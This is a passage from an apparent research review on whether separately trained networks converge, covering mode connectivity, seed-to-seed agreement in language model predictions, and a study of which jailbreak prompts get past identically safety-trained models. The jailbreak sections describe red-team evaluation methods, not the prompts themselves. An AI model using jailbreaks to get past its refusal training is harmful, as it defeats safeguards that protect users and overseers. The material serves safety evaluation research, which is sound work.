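Most modern language models are transformers, in which attention heads control which earlier tokens the model draws on. One can reorder a transformer's neurons without changing its output. One can also reorder its attention heads, rotate its internal representations, or insert an invertible matrix at one point and cancel it at the next, as with the matrix Q in the two-matrix network of Braun and colleagues. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) allowed for more of these changes than neuron reordering alone, and found low or zero barriers between separately trained GPT-2 models and between separately trained image transformers.

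Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to larger models. They compared a method that makes the two sets of weights as similar as possible with one that uses gradient descent to find the harmless changes that most reduce the loss of the mixtures. For language models, they measured the loss on text from Wikipedia:

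| Pair of models | Barrier with no alignment | Aligned by similarity of weights | Aligned by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Large image transformer | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |

Matching by weight similarity barely helped, and it slightly raised the barrier for two of the language-model pairs. Researchers who tried only this method might have concluded that the models were in different basins. The better method also reduced the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 for a pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights. For two OLMo models of about the same size, it left a barrier of 1.53. In each Pythia pair, one model had trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed, so the two models differed in more than their seeds.

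Li and Shen take the low barriers as a sign that networks converge to functionally similar solutions, but their own figures give reasons for caution. In the largest Pythia pair, each original model had a perplexity of about 13 on the Wikipedia text, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. A nine-to-one mixture of the two had a perplexity of about 9.7, better than either original. Harmless changes can't improve the original models, so the method was probably also fitting the mixtures to this kind of text. The loss rises by about 0.48 from the best mixtures near each end to the worst one in the middle, which is much more than the reported barrier of 0.18.

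A low barrier on Wikipedia text did not mean that the mixtures kept the models' other abilities. On a set of science questions, the original Pythia model with a billion weights scored 83.9%, while the mixture scored 64.4% after alignment and 35.5% without it. Alignment recovered much, but not all, of what simple averaging destroyed.

Two models can also have a low barrier because their average combines two different functions. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficiently wide networks can be linearly connected without reordering their neurons, as long as the confidence of the merged network's outputs is adjusted. It attributes this to the merged network giving the same answers as an ensemble, which runs both original networks and combines their outputs. An ensemble can work well when its members make different mistakes, so this kind of connectivity doesn't require the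 two networks to agree.

### Whether different basins mean different behaviour

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a case in which a model's basin did predict how it would behave on unfamiliar inputs. They compared language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT that differed only in the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer.

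One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A model that only checks for shared words would accept both. Researchers can detect this shortcut by testing the model on pairs that share the same words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

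Juneja and colleagues took a hundred models that another team had fine-tuned for this task and measured the barriers between them. The models formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and higher ones between them. Their average accuracy was almost the same on ordinary questions and very different on the special test:

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
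| Ordinary questions | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Pairs with misleading shared words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence largely as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster took account of grammar, but this led many of them to a different shortcut, accepting any second sentence that forms a grammatical unit within the first. Such a model would wrongly infer "the dog barked" from "If the dog barked, the cat ran". Most runs agreed with one another but had not learned what the task was meant to teach. Even the larger cluster's 30.1% is worse than the 50% that guessing would achieve.

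The smaller cluster also scored slightly lower on ordinary questions, so it could simply contain worse models. Juneja and colleagues argue against this because the clusters separate more clearly on the special test. The smaller cluster also tended to avoid the grammatical shortcut better, which a general lack of quality wouldn't explain. Their evidence is weaker for a second task, recognising when two questions mean the same thing. There the clusters differed by only about one point on the special test, and ordinary scores predicted the barriers better.

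On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models was an outlier. High barriers separated it from the other 47, and it outperformed them on kinds of sentence it had not seen in training. The basin that most runs reach is therefore not necessarily the one that generalises best.

The clusters also persisted during fine-tuning. On the question-matching task, some models near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Hebbar and Hubinger hoped for this pattern when they asked whether a test partway through training could predict the finished model. The prediction here concerns a shortcut in reading sentences, and these experiments don't show that it would work for a model's goals.

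Neuron matching did not merge the clusters, because the best order the algorithm found was the one the neurons already had. This is unsurprising for models that start from the same pretrained weights, but the more powerful methods for aligning networks from 2025 and 2026 might give a different result. A curved path can also avoid a barrier. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found curved paths of low loss between separately trained image generators, and Juneja and colleagues found one between models from their two clusters. The loss on ordinary questions stayed almost constant along that path, but the models in between did badly on the misleading pairs.

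There is similar evidence from image classifiers. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports that models in the same basin repeat one another's mistakes more consistently than models that started from different random weights. Sharing a basin is some evidence of shared behaviour, but it doesn't make two models identical, and the reverse inference is even less reliable. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining and slightly different settings, had barriers of similar size after fine-tuning but no clear clusters, and it scored much better on the misleading pairs.

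The fine-tuning recipe also affects whether runs end in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues tried training BERT's new final layer by itself first, so that every run began fine-tuning the whole network from nearly the same weights. This greatly reduced the barriers and largely removed the clusters. The models became more alike, but the distribution of their scores on the misleading pairs shifted only slightly.

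## Whether language models trained from different seeds predict the same words

Sharing a basin is only loosely related to behaving alike, so a more direct test is to give two models the same text and compare their next-token probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues did this for small language models at many points in training. Runs from different seeds first became more alike, then less alike, then slowly more alike again, even though each run improved at prediction almost throughout. By the end, larger models agreed with each other more than smaller ones did, and models agreed much more about common words than about rare ones.

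### How the comparison works

Fehlauer and colleagues used the PolyPythia models, which range from 14 million to 410 million weights and were each trained for 143,000 steps. At each size, they compared the models from five of the ten seeds on 4,662 tokens of text held back from training.

For each token, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs' predictions. Suppose only two words could come next, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

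0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.230 − 0.139 ≈ 0.09 nats

A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. The order of the models matters slightly, since starting from the second one gives 0.10. Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of the expected divergence over pairs of runs and over contexts:

convergence = −E[KL(p, p′)]

Greater disagreement gives a more negative number.

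Some earlier studies instead checked whether two models' scores on individual tokens were correlated. This measure can be misleading at the start of training, when all models give every token nearly the same probability. The models' predictions are then almost identical, but their scores are uncorrelated because the small differences between tokens are random.

### Four phases of agreement

At every size, agreement between seeds went through the same four phases:

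| Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Each token is as likely as it is common, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Context begins to affect the predictions | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | Models make more use of distant context | Rises slowly in larger models |

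In the second phase, the runs agree because they are all learning the same word frequencies. The third phase is more surprising because the runs become less alike even as each gets closer to the true distribution of text.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two kinds of sentence to complete, the right word in each makes up 1% of all text, and both runs divide the remaining probability among other words in the same way. After the second phase, both runs give the right word a probability of 0.01 in both kinds of sentence, so they agree exactly and each has a loss of 4.6 nats. One run then learns the first kind of sentence and raises the right word's probability there to 0.5, and the other does the same for the second kind. Each run's average loss falls to about 2.6, but the divergence between them rises from zero to about 1.1. Once each run also learns the other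 kind of sentence, they agree again and each has a loss of 0.69.

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads, the pattern-continuing circuits that Nanda pointed to, may stabilise training and start the final phase. Their evidence is that the models begin to benefit more from distant context at about step 2,000. This is only a coincidence in timing, and other work suggests that the heads start to form earlier. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted an equation for when they first appear:

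steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. The PolyPythia models used batches of about 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so induction heads should first appear at roughly 390 steps, near the start of the sharp divergence. Their first appearance therefore doesn't seem to end the divergence, though they may still help runs agree once fully developed.

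The learning rate may also affect agreement, because it rises gradually during the early steps, when agreement changes fastest. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort the phases. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since the three smallest models had the same learning rates and still differed in how much their seeds agreed.

### Which models and which words agree

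In the last phase, predictions from different seeds reconverged faster for larger models. For the smallest models, they barely reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they began. Untrained models make similar predictions because they have learned nothing yet, so two trained models can be just as far apart as two untrained ones while both predict far better.

Agreement also depended heavily on the word. Models from different seeds kept most of their early gains in agreement on frequent tokens, but ended up further apart on rare tokens than before training. They converged more on function words, such as "the", "she" and "must", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Even models with 410 million weights agreed no better on nouns at the end of training than at the start, and they agreed less on some types of noun. Function words are also common, but a regression that included frequency,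 part of speech and model size together supported the same conclusions.

Divergence varied even more between individual tokens. It averaged 0.013 nats for "ptions", 0.41 for "known", and 2.87 for "LEY". "ptions" is a word ending that the preceding letters largely determine. The models agreed closely on tokens that were very easy for the fully trained models to predict. Among other tokens, difficulty made little difference to agreement.

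In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) tested five other pretraining runs on a million tokens of unseen text and found a similar effect of frequency. Predictions of frequent tokens varied less between runs, and the models were less likely to forget these tokens during training. Sudden rises and falls in the loss on particular tokens were also surprisingly consistent across runs.

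Fehlauer and colleagues checked whether the phases were specific to next-word prediction. They compared how strongly different seeds favoured the grammatical sentence in pairs from BLiMP, a test in which only one sentence of each pair is grammatical, and found broadly the same phases. They also examined MultiBERT, a set of BERT models from different seeds that fill in hidden words rather than continue a text. The sharp divergence and slow reconvergence appeared there too, but they could not check the first two phases because no saved models exist between the start and step 20,000.

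*PolyPythias* used Cohen's kappa to measure how much seeds agree on multiple-choice questions. Kappa is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two seeds would agree 25% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree about 62% of the time. The early peak may only reflect models making the same wrong choices before they could answer properly. But the plateau suggests that the slow return to agreement in word probabilities did not extend to the models' answers.

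### Evidence from larger models

The main limitation of these results is model size, since 410 million weights is tiny by current standards. Five seeds per size is also a small sample, and the text was in English. One of Fehlauer and colleagues' five runs at 410 million weights, seed 3, is an outlier. *PolyPythias* found that two of the ten seeds at that size, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in loss and finished with poor scores. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs among the five runs, so runs without such jumps may agree more than the average over all pairs.

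Some evidence suggests that agreement keeps growing in larger models with more training. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models with a billion weights each from different seeds on the same data. They had each model continue the openings of a million web pages, then trained a classifier to tell which model had written a passage. It was right 46% of the time, against 33% for guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted tokens scored 44.5%, so most of the detectable difference lay in how often the models used particular tokens. The first classifier reached 85% on six models from different developers, where guessing would score 17%.

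Suzuki and colleagues also trained models on up to a trillion tokens, varying either the data order or the starting weights. In both cases the models became harder to tell apart as training went on. However, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that statistical tests could still match trained models to their own random starting weights, even when all the models had seen the same data in the same order.

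At a larger scale, the evidence is test scores rather than word predictions. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, changing only the seed for the starting weights. On HellaSwag, the test of choosing plausible endings, the average final score was 70.1%, with a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it was 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The small number of problems accounts for some of that spread. All ten runs used the same data order, so runs might differ more when the seed also changes that order.

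On some tests, including a standard test of general knowledge, the models still scored close to chance, so their similar scores show only that none of them had learned the task.

### Development that repeats across seeds

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared when and where different seeds develop attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding token, using nine PolyPythia seeds at each of four model sizes. In nearly every case these heads appeared at around step 1,000, and their growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. The layer they formed in varied more between seeds. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to form in one layer for some seeds and a neighbouring layer for others.

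Induction heads also form at a predictable point in training. The equation from Aoyama and colleagues fits models from 50 million to 7 billion weights without a term for model size, and its predictions correlate with the observed timing at 0.986. When they repeated six configurations with three seeds each, the timing varied little, so it depends mainly on the training recipe rather than the seed.

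Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the larger-scale organisation of four two-layer models, each with 3 million weights and trained from a different seed. They slightly varied the weights of each attention head and measured how the change in overall loss related to the change in loss on each token. This gave every token a profile of 16 numbers, one per head. They then plotted the tokens on a map for each model, with similar profiles close together. All four maps had the same elongated shape, with word beginnings, word endings and repeated patterns in similar regions. Each also had a "fin" of tokens that follow long runs of spaces, which suggests that the models had learned to count spaces.

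The seeds gave these jobs to different heads. The second seed had one induction head and the fourth had two, in different positions. The fin also developed differently, splitting off from the rest of the map for a time in two seeds but not in the others. Wang and colleagues compare the shared layout to an animal's body plan. The result may not extend to larger models, and the mapping method can distort distances, but it shows that models can share an overall organisation without using the same parts for the same jobs. (Whether separately trained models also share internal representations is a broader question.)

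Models trained from different seeds can develop the same undesirable traits at about the same point in training. In *PolyPythias*, models across seeds learned to match pronouns to gender between about steps 100 and 1,000, and over the same period they developed a strong preference for male words in sentences about occupations and similar subjects. They shared this bias because they had learned from the same text.

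### Runs that fail to reach the others' level

Some runs turn out differently from the rest. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2's smallest design from eight seeds, using an ordinary recipe. Five runs finished with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. That failure rate is far higher than in *PolyPythias*, where two of fifty runs were outliers, so it evidently depends on the recipe.

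These failures were easy to detect with an ordinary measure of quality, but examining the models' internals could have given the wrong impression. By one of Oskin's measures, a component's weights were a more accurate guide to which inputs activate it in all three failed models than in any of the successful ones. Here, internals that were easier to read were a sign that a model had lost much of its variety.

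Predicting such a failure early is harder. In *PolyPythias*, statistics of the two outliers' weights became abnormal long before their test scores fell. But the final score could not be forecast reliably until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, which leaves little time to intervene.

Even healthy runs can differ in whether they acquire a particular ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested all ten PolyPythia seeds at each size on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared suddenly and at different points in training, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds eventually learned to continue the sequence, though at different times.

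This is compatible with the regular timing that Trott found, because he averaged attention over thousands of words of ordinary text, while Baherwani and colleagues tested single prompts that need several heads to work together. Baherwani and colleagues also took the model saved just before an ability appeared and gave it the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model saved just after. The earlier model then showed much of the ability, so the missing patterns were a cause of its failure.

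Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show that an average can hide this kind of split. They trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. One-layer models failed on the longer numbers however wide they were, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on.

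The same thing happened with a real language model. Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion weights, randomised its last layers in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, one group of copies scored close to zero because they had not relearned the answer format, while the rest scored at least as well as guessing. All copies of a model three times the size relearned the format. More capacity made the runs more alike, but only in an ability they were directly trained on.

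### Why common words reveal little about rare situations

Safety often depends on situations that hardly ever occur in ordinary text, such as an agent discovering that nobody is monitoring it, so an average over ordinary text gives them almost no weight. If such a situation accounted for one token in a million, and two models diverged there by 5 nats, a very large disagreement, it would add only 0.000005 nats to their average divergence. A random sample of 4,662 tokens would have less than a 0.5% chance of including one such token.

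Two models can also differ in an important way within a single situation even when the divergence between them is small. If one model takes a harmful action with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.000001, the divergence is at most about 0.006 nats, roughly a fifteenth of the difference in the two-word example. Over a million such situations, the first model would take the action about 1,000 times and the second about once.

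Training also has less influence on what models do in rare situations. Common words appear so often that training repeatedly corrects any run that gets their probabilities wrong. It corrects errors on rare words less often and provides no direct correction for situations missing from the data, so behaviour there depends on what the model has generalised from other cases. The greater disagreement on rare tokens fits this explanation, although a rare situation need not involve rare tokens, since a dangerous request can consist entirely of common words.

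Larger models and longer training may also reduce disagreement on rare words, but the average alone doesn't establish this. Most of the models in these experiments also had no safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that none of the earlier studies of pretraining seeds it reviews, including those by Madaan et al. and Fehlauer et al., used a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

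## Identical safety training and different refusals

In an experiment published in October 2026, models from different pretraining runs on the same data received identical safety training to make them refuse harmful requests. They agreed only partly on what to refuse, and the prompts they failed to refuse differed noticeably between models. Earlier experiments with BERT had pointed to the same problem.

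### Equal scores on familiar sentences

The hundred BERT models that Juneja and colleagues sorted into two clusters came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). They were all fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only the seed changed between runs.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary questions, and on average two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of them. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object swap places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

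The runs did agree on some unusual sentences, but their shared answer was wrong. Nearly all of them concluded from "The student was stopped by the doctor" that the student stopped the doctor. No run scored above 4% on pairs of this kind.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, so which one a run reaches depends on small random differences. They expect even more variation if pretraining were repeated too.

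D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The resulting defects vary from run to run, whereas a flaw in the data can give every model the same defect. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around the cancers in a set of skin photographs, all the models will learn to rely on the ink because the marks predict cancer in those photographs.

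D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. They also pretrained BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times. On the task that McCoy and colleagues used, ordinary accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but scores on many special tests differed systematically between pretraining runs. The pretraining seed also affected how strongly models relied on gender stereotypes about occupations, and a model's ordinary score was a poor predictor of this. They concluded that such a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, and that claims about a training method require testing several seeds.

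Some differences between runs are due only to which test questions happened to be chosen. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times on one task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of its variation was real. A comparison of refusals between runs also has to separate real differences from this kind of noise.

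### How to compare two models' refusals

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chi-Wei Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a body of text and the rules for filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, they took three models with a billion weights each, pretrained from different seeds on 100 billion tokens.

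They put each of these 75 models through the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on a large set of conversations, some of which demonstrated refusals. The second stage trained the models to favour the better of two answers.

The researchers then gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's training to refuse. They collected 20 answers to each prompt from each model. Another model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The non-refusal rate is the share of coherent answers that are not refusals. If a model gives 20 coherent answers to a prompt and 15 are refusals, its rate on that prompt is 0.25.

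A single answer per prompt would be unreliable, because language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Much of this instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what a model should refuse.

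Chi-Wei Chang and colleagues compared two models by correlating their non-refusal rates across all the prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of rates rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation doesn't measure how often each model fails to refuse overall, so it would still be 1 if one model's rate were 0.1 higher than the other's on every prompt.

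Even 20 answers leave some noise. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 0.5, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11. Two identical models would therefore correlate at less than 1. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' measured rates. To estimate each one, the researchers correlated the rates from that model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers. If that correlation is h, the rates based on all 20 answers have reliability 2h/(1 + h).

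For one data recipe, models that shared a pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, and reliabilities were around 0.944. Dividing the first by the second gives a corrected correlation of 0.985. The researchers checked this correction on twelve models that they had post-trained a second time from the same pretrained weights and with the same seed. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions averaged 0.9999, close to the 1 expected if both versions behave identically.

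### Which prompts fail

The researchers compared models that shared a pretraining run, models that shared only a data recipe, and models that shared neither. All the models had the same architecture and safety training.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Second model's failure rate on the first model's worst prompts, relative to the first | Near-certain failures that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
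| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The three averages were in the same order for all 25 data recipes.

The correlation of 0.811 is still high. Squaring it shows that one model's rates account for about 66% of the variation in the other's, compared with 97% for models that share a run. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since some prompts are easy for almost any model to refuse and others are hard.

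The third column of the table covers the 10% of prompts on which the first model failed most often. A model from another run of the same data recipe failed on them nearly as often. The last column uses a stricter test, counting a prompt as a near-certain failure if a model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. Even models from the same run agreed on only 75.0% of these, partly because sampling noise can push a rate just above or below the threshold. The 60.9% should therefore be compared with 75.0%, not 100%.

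The pattern of failures was distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and searched 75 candidates for the other model from the same run by correlating their failure rates. They found the right one every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run was much harder. They were right 48% of the time (24 out of 50), compared with 4% for guessing.

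The post-training seed mattered much less here than the fine-tuning seed did for BERT. This may be because BERT needed a new final layer with random starting weights, whereas here the seed changed only the order of the examples. The tasks and the amount of training also differed, so this explanation is untested.

The small effect of the data recipe also depends on which recipes the researchers compared. The 25 recipes came from five groups of source data, and some differed only in filtering or mixing proportions. Pretraining on very different text might change the pattern of refusals more.

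### Why the same seed can lead to a different model

Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed should in principle reproduce it. Chi-Wei Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice this way. After safety training, models from the original run and the two reruns correlated with one another at 0.844 on average. That is much closer to the 0.814 for models pretrained on the same data recipe with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that share a pretraining run.

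The likely cause is rounding. The chips that train a model add up many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real training uses more digits, but the same effect occurs, only smaller. The researchers suspect one part of the training code but did not isolate it.

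In a separate check of three runs trained from one seed, almost every block of weights differed by a few parts per million after the first step. The difference grew to about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of pretraining, the first full rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. Kwok and colleagues found the same early sensitivity when they altered a single weight.

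The reruns' slight advantage over different seeds, 0.844 against 0.814, may not be a general effect. It comes from repeating just one run, and it reversed on harmless prompts, where a refusal is usually a mistake. On those prompts, same-seed pairs averaged 0.819 and different-seed pairs 0.851.

The researchers also tested the starting weights and the data order separately. They trained one new run with the starting weights of a first released model and the data order of a second, and another with the reverse:

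| What the two pretraining runs share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither | 0.823 |

Neither factor had a detectable effect. The researchers' main margin of error, about ±0.008, covers only uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The comparison used four pretraining runs, and leaving out one run at a time gave standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.05, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

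Models from one pretraining run seem to agree because they start from the same pretrained weights. To get a second model with the same pattern of refusals, a developer would need to copy those weights. Reusing the random seed would be enough only if the software and hardware performed every calculation in the same order.

### How often a model fails

The data recipe affected how often models failed more than which prompts they failed on. It accounted for 49% of the variation between models in non-refusal rate averaged over all the prompts, while the pretraining run accounted for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%.

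This fits the correlations, because two models can fail equally often on different prompts. Suppose a test has ten prompts, and each model from one data recipe fails on four while each model from another fails on two. The data recipe then predicts the number of failures exactly, but two models from the first recipe might share only one or two failures.

Even for the overall rate, one model per data recipe was a poor guide. When the researchers compared two recipes using a single model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models from each recipe. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because each single model also counts towards its own recipe's average.

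The mistakes are frequent because the noise is about as large as the differences between recipes. When a single model's rate is used to estimate its recipe's average, the standard error is 3.44 points, and the standard deviation of the averages is 3.5 points. With three pretraining runs, the standard error falls to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points. Reducing it to one point would take about twelve runs.

The random seed used in later fine-tuning can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. They repeated each combination with five seeds and gave each resulting model a harmfulness score, the share of 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled.

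The spread was largest for a model with about a billion weights, after four passes through the data. Its score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that spread comes from randomness in the answers, since the score of one fine-tuned model also varied across repeated tests.

Fine-tuning these two models on the ordinary data raised the harmfulness score substantially with every seed Fraser and colleagues used. A single run would have been enough to detect the damage, but not to measure it precisely or to show that one of two similar methods is safer. They recommend repeating the fine-tuning in any study that makes such a comparison, even if that means testing fewer models.

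### Errors by the judge and the limits of small models

The judge in the jailbreak experiment overestimated the non-refusal rate, putting it at 0.528 on average. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand and found that the judge caught almost every real non-refusal but also counted many refusals as non-refusals. Correcting for this lowers the average rate to 0.278.

Such errors could also make models from the same run look too similar. Their answers are often nearly identical, so the judge may mislabel them in the same way. To check this, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. By their labels, models from the same run correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479, a gap of 0.156. The judge's labels for the same answers gave a larger gap of 0.203. The two correlations from the human labels are low because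 this check used only three answers per prompt and no noise correction.

Sharing a run therefore makes a difference by human labels too, but the size of that difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The check doesn't rule out that the judge exaggerates the gap considerably. The overall pattern held with a different model as the judge, and also with different safety examples in fine-tuning.

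Model size is a more serious limitation, since a billion weights is very small by current standards. For one data recipe, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only a data recipe was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. A further decline would fit the evidence that larger models agree more on the next word, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. All the models also belong to one family and share an architecture, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning.

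Leading models also refuse far more reliably than these, so comparing them would depend on rarer failures. A comparable experiment on leading models would require several complete pretraining runs of each, and nobody has published one.

### What testing one checkpoint can show

A safety test is direct evidence about the checkpoint tested. Developers usually release many copies of one set of weights, so this is often the evidence users need most. Variation between training runs matters when someone applies the result to a different model or to the training method.

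The result should carry over well to a model made by repeating the same post-training on the same pretrained weights, because such models failed on nearly the same prompts in the jailbreak experiment. A developer therefore shouldn't expect repeating post-training with a new seed to remove particular weaknesses. The experiment does not show how much would carry over if the developer changed the post-training data or method, because the researchers compared models only within each set of safety examples.

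A model from a new pretraining run needs new tests, even if the data and safety training stay the same. Most of the prompts that caused the old model's worst failures would probably still cause failures in the new one, so they are a good place to start. But testing only those prompts would miss some failures specific to the new model. In the terms of the earlier five-run example, the runs are neither independent nor identical, so a developer can learn a good deal about the next run by testing one, but can't be sure how the next will behave on a given prompt.

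Two checkpoints with equal scores may also respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining separate copies of a partly pretrained model, one on ordinary web pages and another on safety material, which included harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. This additional pretraining was about 1% as long as the pretraining before it.

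Both copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, after which their scores for refusals, general ability and following instructions differed by only about a point. Training on general preferences between answers came next, and it lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the copy previously trained on web pages and by 24.0 points for the one trained on safety material. The pattern held across three seeds and in a second model family.

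The safety material also gave this protection only when it came last in pretraining, and the effect nearly disappeared when that final stretch was a much smaller fraction of pretraining. Lu and colleagues' result shows that refusal tests partway through post-training can miss a difference that affects how much a model refuses at the end. It does not show how much two seeds would differ, because they changed the data deliberately.

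## Whether models share internal representations and algorithms

Researchers can't learn everything that matters about a model from its outputs, so they also compare models' internals. They compare representations by checking whether two models treat the same inputs as similar to each other, and algorithms by checking whether the models work out their answers in the same way.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The claim extends well beyond runs that differ only in seed to models with different recipes, including a model trained only on images and one trained only on text. Several papers in 2026 disputed how much of the claim is supported by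 better measurement.

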